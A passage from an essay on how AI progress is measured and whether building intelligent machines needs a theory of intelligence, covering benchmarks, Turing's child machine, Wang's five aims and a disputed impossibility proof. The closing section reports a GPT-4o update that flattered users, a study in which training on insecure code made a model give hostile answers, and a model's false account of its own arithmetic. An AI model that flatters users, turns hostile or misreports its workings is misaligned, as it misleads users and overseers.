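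The review counted design weaknesses. It did not show that half of all benchmarks give wrong answers, and a poorly defined test may still identify the better model. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that a test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. A high score on graduate-level science questions is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general. A benchmark's name can encourage the broader claim. Humanity's Last Exam sounds as if it covers everything people know, but 41 percent of it is mathematics, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026).

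ARC has had problems of this kind too. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, compared eight systems' scores on the public and hidden puzzles of the original test. All eight scored lower on the hidden puzzles, by 5 to 38 percentage points. The survey attributes the gap to the hidden puzzles being harder, but systems tuned to the public set by their builders would show the same pattern. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's usual number code for colours without being given it, a sign that its training had included ARC puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) also examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

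The Winograd Schema Challenge is a clear example of a benchmark that stopped working. Levesque, who defended judging by behaviour with his example of adding twenty numbers, proposed it in 2011 as a replacement for the imitation game. It needs no judge and does not reward deception. A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque thought a machine would need common sense about objects and sizes to answer such questions correctly, and that looking up which words usually occur together would not help.

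By 2019 a language model was answering 90 percent of a standard set of 273 questions correctly. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that word associations gave away some of the answers after all. They wrote a much larger set, WinoGrande, and used a program to filter out those questions. The best model scored 79 percent, while people scored 94 percent. Levesque's colleague Leora Morgenstern and others later concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that machines had passed the challenge without acquiring common sense.

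Levesque's mistake was understandable, because in 2011 no known program could do well by association alone, so a high score would have been good evidence of common sense. Training on enormous amounts of text then allowed machines to get the answers in a way he had not foreseen. Any test of behaviour relies on assumptions about how else a machine might get the answers, and developers keep finding new ways. Today's models do well on WinoGrande too, but to find out whether they have common sense, researchers need questions that the models would get wrong if they relied on likely shortcuts.

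### The reply that prediction is enough

One can answer most of these complaints by requiring only that a test predict performance. Binet's tests for children were useful because they predicted how pupils would do at school, whatever they measured. Legg and Hutter note that modern intelligence tests give stable scores and predict performance in mentally demanding work, while experts still argue about whether the tests measure intelligence. Someone choosing between two AI models may likewise need only a number that predicts which will do better.

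Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one overall score for each model. The score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This trend is useful to anyone planning ahead, and measuring it did not require a definition of intelligence. ARC Prize says its test pinpointed the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering.

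But a test has to predict something specific, and someone has to check that it does. The University of Sydney article warns that a model with top marks on Humanity's Last Exam may still be poor at a given person's work, and advises people to write their own tests from tasks they need done. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, did so poorly at the simple puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. Its score on those games would have been a very poor predictor of its mathematical ability. Psychologists could rely on a few tests to predict a child's progress because the next child was much like the last, but each generation of models may differ from the one before in ways that matter, so the tests have to be checked again for each one.

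Prediction also doesn't help settle whether a machine has reached general intelligence, a question that many people want a test to answer and that can have financial consequences.

### General intelligence in a contract

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard of behaviour involves no judge and almost no psychology, but somebody still has to decide which work counts and how to compare performance. When GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) pointed out that the result left open whether the model met OpenAI's standard. OpenAI had published no score for the model on GDPval, a test built from the products of professional work.

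The definition of AGI mattered because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company and received rights to its technology. The original agreement excluded AGI from those rights and left OpenAI's board to decide when the company had achieved it. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

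This measure fails as an account of intelligence, because a company might earn $100 billion from a very good advertising program, or nothing from a brilliant machine that it gave away. But the two companies wanted a standard that accountants could check, and for that purpose it was better than every measure described above.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since made their contract depend less on a declaration of AGI. Under an October 2025 agreement, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such declaration by OpenAI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even after one. They revised the terms again in April 2026 so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of how far its technology progresses. The companies never agreed in public on how to recognise AGI, and instead rewrote the contract so that they would seldom need to.

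## What each side implies for the design of research

A research group has to choose what to build next and how to tell whether the result is an improvement, so it can't put off deciding what to aim for as easily as OpenAI and Microsoft did in their contract. Turing made both choices in the last section of his 1950 paper, without a definition of intelligence or a theory of the brain.

### Turing's child machine

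Turing thought the main difficulty was writing the program, so he estimated how long it would take by hand. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits,

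Turing estimated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, could program a machine to play the imitation game in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". The estimate is loose, because he didn't say whether the thousand digits were binary or decimal. A decimal digit is worth about 3.3 binary ones, so in decimal the job would take about 14 years. But he was right to look for another method. Sixty people each writing a thousand binary digits a day would need about 730,000 years to write out a trillion 16-bit weights.

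Turing proposed to program a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. Nobody would get this child machine right at the first attempt, so experimenters should teach one, see how well it learns, change it and try again. He compared the process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, the changes as mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

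Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments, which make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. Turing saw that these signals carry very little information. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. If English carries about one bit per character, a poem of 1,500 characters would take at least 1,500 yes-or-no answers. The teacher therefore also needs to give the machine instructions in some language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" for him to call the experiment a success. Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper suggests that Turing meant his 1948 experiments with a network on paper, which he had organised into a universal machine by a technique unlike the teaching of a child.

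Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. His plan therefore needs no theory of how adults think, but it relies on a guess that a child's brain has little built-in structure, like a notebook with blank sheets. If much of human intelligence depends on structure that evolution has built into the brain, a machine with little built-in structure is a poor place to start.

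### Five aims for AI

Researchers who share Turing's impatience with definitions still have to choose what to imitate. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that they cannot stop work until everybody accepts a definition. But he argued that every AI researcher has a working definition, including those who think the whole debate a waste of time, because their choice of goals and tests reveals one. He described people and machines by what they perceive, the internal states they pass through and the actions they take, and found five views of which of these a machine should share with people. How much theory each aim requires at the start follows largely from what the machine has to share. Chess makes a convenient example:

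| Aim | What the machine shares with people | Progress in chess | Theory needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Perceptions, internal states and actions | A model of a player's brain reproduces its activity during a game | How neurons work, and which details matter |
| Behaviour | Perceptions and actions | Nobody can tell its moves, including its blunders, from a person's | Little about the mind, but a way to compare behaviour |
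| Capability | Solutions to certain problems | It beats stronger players | None about the mind, but a choice of problems |
| Function | Ways of getting from a problem to a solution, such as planning | It plans further ahead | A division of the mind into functions, and an account of each |
| Principle | A general way of getting from experience to action | It learns chess, and other games, from little practice | A theory of what makes behaviour intelligent |

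The aims can conflict, because a machine meant to behave like a person should make mistakes about as often as people do, while a machine meant to win should make fewer. Wang therefore rejected the idea that all these aims lead to the same result, and thought that each project needs one main aim. He argued that even an accurate model of the brain would not automatically behave as people do, since human behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from his course at Temple University, warns that it may be neither possible nor necessary to reproduce some details of the brain and of human psychology.

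Wang preferred to define intelligence by a principle, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which excludes a program that simply tries every possibility. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. Wang also admitted that most people would doubt such a definition can work until somebody uses it to build a system they accept as intelligent. So even a researcher who starts from a theory may have to build the machine before others accept the theory.

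### Dartmouth, Newell and Simon, and Brooks

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College and gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. Like the imitation game, this goal requires no theory of what happens inside the machine. But they also conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, which suggests describing intelligence before building the machine.

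Gonçalves credits the loose definition with holding the field together while its techniques and tasks changed. Wang blames the founders' vague ideas of intelligence for leaving AI without a common theory or agreed tests. Both may be right, since a definition that excludes hardly any methods also gives researchers little help in choosing among them.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted descriptions of thought that a computer could run. In the late 1950s they and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, which compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. For example, someone who has to take a child to school notices the distance, thinks of the car, finds that the battery is flat, and sets about getting a new one. Newell and Simon had students think aloud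 as they solved logic problems, and compared what they said with the program's steps. Even a fast program was a poor result for this purpose if it found the answer in a way no person would.

For Newell and Simon, the program was itself the theory, so they did not have to finish a theory before they started building. Simon later said that AI has two goals, one to get computers to do smart things "so that human beings don't have to do them" and the other to simulate people and find out how they work (quoted in van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). In 1957 he expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle the full range of problems that people do. The General Problem Solver never came close, partly because for each new kind of problem somebody had to tell it which differences mattered and which actions reduced them.

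Rodney Brooks started from simpler abilities, such as moving about without bumping into things. He built robots from layers of simple reactions instead of giving them a detailed internal model of the room. One of them, Herbert, wandered around the offices of MIT's AI laboratory, picked up empty drink cans and took them to the rubbish. Unlike earlier robots, it could work in a cluttered office that changed without warning. A later robot, Cog, had a movable torso, cameras for eyes and a touch-sensitive hand, and was meant to learn. Copeland connects this work with Turing's suggestion that researchers might give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English. Brooks complained that AI had "all but ignored" this path, but the first machines that learned to converse had no bodies.

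### Sutton's argument for computation

Richard Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning, went further than Turing in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers should avoid building their theories of human thinking into machines even when they have such theories. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around the knowledge of strong players. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on what people knew about words and the vocal tract. Sutton reasoned that built-in knowledge helps at first, but because computing keeps getting cheaper, methods that improve with more computing, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake it.

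Brooks replied within days that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Engineers had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks did not have to learn this from scratch. He was right about that, but this design builds in a fact about pictures, and Sutton objected mainly to building in theories of how people think.

*What cognitive science can learn from AI* gives another reason to distrust theories that work on small problems. The amount and variety of experience can change what a system learns, so the best solution to a toy problem may not be the best one at full scale. The method that handles many tasks together may also differ from the best method for each one alone. This is a problem for researchers who hope to explain mental functions one at a time and combine the explanations later.

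### How far language models fit Turing's plan

Developers of large language models begin with random weights, which are about as blank as Turing's notebook. They try many designs, keep those that learn best, and know little about how the trained models work internally. Their methods also avoid the difficulty Turing saw with rewards, which is that they carry little information. Marking a 1,000-token answer right or wrong provides at most one bit. At about four characters per token, 1,000 tokens of ordinary text carry about 4,000 bits, so a network can learn far more from predicting the text. This is one reason to train a model on text first and use rewards later.

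Language models are trained quite differently from the child machine Turing described. He assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child, but language models need vastly more words than a child does. They also have no teacher who points to things and names them. Most of their training text is what people wrote for one another.

In Wang's terms, the first stage of training aims at behaviour, because the network has to predict what a person wrote. Much of the later training aims at capability. Combining the two aims has worked better than his warning about conflict between them would suggest, but the conflict hasn't disappeared. GPT-4.5, for instance, passed for human much more often with a persona than without one.

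So developers needed an enormous record of what intelligent people had written, but not a theory of human intelligence. A supporter of the brain-first argument can fairly say that they copied something from natural intelligence, but they copied its products, which they could do without knowing how brains had produced them.

Gonçalves also credits Turing with anticipating that models improve in characteristic ways once they pass certain thresholds of data and computing power. Turing compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, the disturbance from a stray neutron soon dies away, but in a large enough one it grows. He asked whether a machine, given one idea, might likewise produce a whole theory. An AI system that develops a long proof from a short conjecture fits this comparison more closely than a model that improves with more data and computing power.

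### The embodied Turing test

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues rejected Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook. They pointed out that evolution has prepared animals to be born with most of the skills they need, or to learn them from very little experience. The 27 authors, who included Jeff Hawkins, Yann LeCun and Konrad Kording, wanted AI researchers to learn from the brain circuits behind these skills.

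Zador and colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would work up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, comparing each model with recordings of the living animal. They expected the last step to human intelligence to be fairly small, because abstract thought evolved recently and depends on much older skills of perception and movement.

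Language models are evidence against that order of work, since they learned to prove theorems without first learning to climb trees. The test can still be used to study movement, which is worth doing for anyone who wants useful robots. The 2026 fly simulation shows how hard even the lower steps are, because its builders had to write the rule for turning by hand.

The proposal shares a weakness with the imitation game. A machine that built better dams than any beaver would fail, just as French's helicopters failed to pass for seagulls. The test also measures only behaviour, so an engineer who knew nothing about neurons could build a machine that passed. Zador and colleagues have reasons to think neuroscience would help, but a pass would not show that neuroscience had helped.

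Other brain-inspired programmes differ widely in what they would borrow from the brain. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* lists talks from a November 2024 workshop held by the US National Institutes of Health. Topics included computing with astrocytes (brain cells that are not neurons), the branches of single neurons, lessons from insects and digital models of the cortex. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, thinks none of this will be enough without a new theory of computation that describes both neurons and machines. A researcher who accepted that view would have to wait much longer than one who wanted to build an artificial squirrel.

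### A proof that learning cannot work, and a reply

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to settle the matter mathematically. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike machine by training it on human behaviour. She can have as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

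She also has a very low standard to meet. If people might do any of four things in a situation and only one is suitable, a random choice is right 25 percent of the time. Her program has to beat chance by a margin that may shrink, though not too quickly, as situations get more complicated. If describing a situation takes *n* bits, a margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> is acceptable. For *n* = 100, the program would need to be right only 25.01 percent of the time. Her method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

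The proof compares her task with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair a string of *n* bits with an answer of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The puzzle is to say which. The argument then runs:

1. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in a reasonable time as *n* grows.
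2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning.
3. Anyone could then run her method several times on examples from the puzzle, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program did better than chance, a perfect program would exist. If it didn't, there would very probably be none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 1.
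6. So Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Like step 1, the conclusion depends on an assumption about hard problems that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Van Rooij and colleagues inferred that anything engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that claims that human-level AI is inevitable are false. They recommended using ideas from computing to construct and criticise theories of the mind, without trying to build a mind. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite approach of building models that can handle the real problems people face and then working out how the models do it.

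Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in step 3. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but step 3 applies it to whatever examples the puzzle contains. A method that works well on human behaviour could fail on those examples. The proof therefore shows only that no method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists already knew.

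If the argument were sound, one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" and prove that no machine can learn to recognise objects in the photo collection ImageNet, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Convolutional networks learned ImageNet because photographs have regularities that suit the networks' design. Human behaviour has regularities too. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

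Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) gives the example of a person who enciphers messages with a secret list of random numbers. Nobody can learn to predict the result without the list, but this is hardly what people mean by intelligence. A full repair would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, including what counts as humanlike. The paper finds that arguments about the limits of language models are often hard to prove because cognitive science is not developed enough. Proving that nobody can build a humanlike machine by learning from data would therefore require much of the theory that people who build machines this way do without.

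Language models are also some evidence against applying the theorem to people. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens predicts the next word of human writing far more often than a random guess would. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their result concerns what happens as situations become more complicated, and that writing is only part of behaviour. Those would be fair points, but they also claimed that existing systems fail to meet Dr Ingenia's low standard, which is hard to believe for text.

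A companion result would be a problem for people who want to finish a theory first. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a proof by Patricia Rich and others that the task of another imaginary scientist, Dr Conjectura, is also intractable. She tries to infer a theory of the mind from data about its behaviour and inner workings. If such results ruled out building a mind by learning, they would seem to rule out explaining one from data as well. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that there is no general procedure for either, and conclude that cognitive science has to go slowly.

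### General intelligence as a goal

The proof concerns whether engineers can reach human-level AI by learning from data. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, ask whether general intelligence is a sensible goal. They argue that the term "AGI" gives a false impression of agreement, because people use it to mean different things. If nobody has said what a system is supposed to do, an experiment can hardly show that it failed, and researchers can fit almost any result to the goal afterwards.

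Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to definitions that hide a choice of values behind mathematics, and give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. They use the term "generality debt" for what happens when developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for, by analogy with shortcuts in software that somebody has to fix later. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them.

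On this view, researchers can build systems without first defining intelligence. A group that wants to translate medical leaflets needs a good way to judge translations, but it can leave intelligence undefined. Like Turing, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues replace a vague question with a more definite one.

The success of language models supports general methods better than it supports general intelligence as a target. One could object to specific research goals because general systems have often outperformed those built for narrow purposes. A model trained to predict text proved useful for translation, programming and mathematics, which a committee listing specific goals in 2015 would probably not have planned. But predicting the next token is itself a very specific goal, and developers can measure progress at it exactly.

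### What it costs to build without a theory

People made tide tables long before they knew what caused the tides. An article from Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, uses this example to warn that an AI model that predicts behaviour does not thereby explain it. The example is also a fair illustration of what AI builders can do without an explanation. A table made from a harbour's past tides works as long as the harbour stays much the same, but it is little help in predicting the tides after a wall is built across it.

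Developers have something like a tide table for language models. The average penalty for predicting text falls fairly smoothly as they add data and computing power, so they can estimate it for a larger model before they train it. They are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
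|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a task takes many steps, steady improvement at each step looks like a sudden new ability if researchers score only the final result. Van Rooij and colleagues cite research that attributes many apparent leaps to this choice of score. But a person who needs all 20 steps of a task done correctly does get something new. To predict this, a developer would have to know which steps the task requires and how reliable the model is at each. Marr wanted a theory that would identify the steps.

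OpenAI evidently lacked such knowledge in July 2026, when it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Another of its models did far better only two months later. Developers who cannot explain a model's weakness have little basis for predicting how long it will last.

It is also harder to be sure that a model will behave well in untested situations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively, although most of the company's tests before release had looked good. Earlier that year, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time when asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training examples said that the flawed code was for a computer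 security class.

That comparison suggests that the apparent purpose of the code mattered. Betley and colleagues learned this from the kind of controlled experiment Rahimi had asked for. Such experiments can replace some of the missing theory, but researchers have to think of the right experiment first. Asking a model how it works is not a safe substitute for experiments, since Claude's account of how it adds numbers was false.

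A theory of *natural* intelligence might not solve these problems. It might explain why people flatter one another but not why a particular network does. People trust pilots and surgeons without a complete theory of the brain, relying on examinations, a record of past work and long experience of how people behave. Developers can test a model and keep records of its work, but they have much less experience of how such systems go wrong, and each new generation may go wrong differently. To predict how, they would need a theory of what training does to networks, and a theory of the brain would help only as far as networks and brains work alike.
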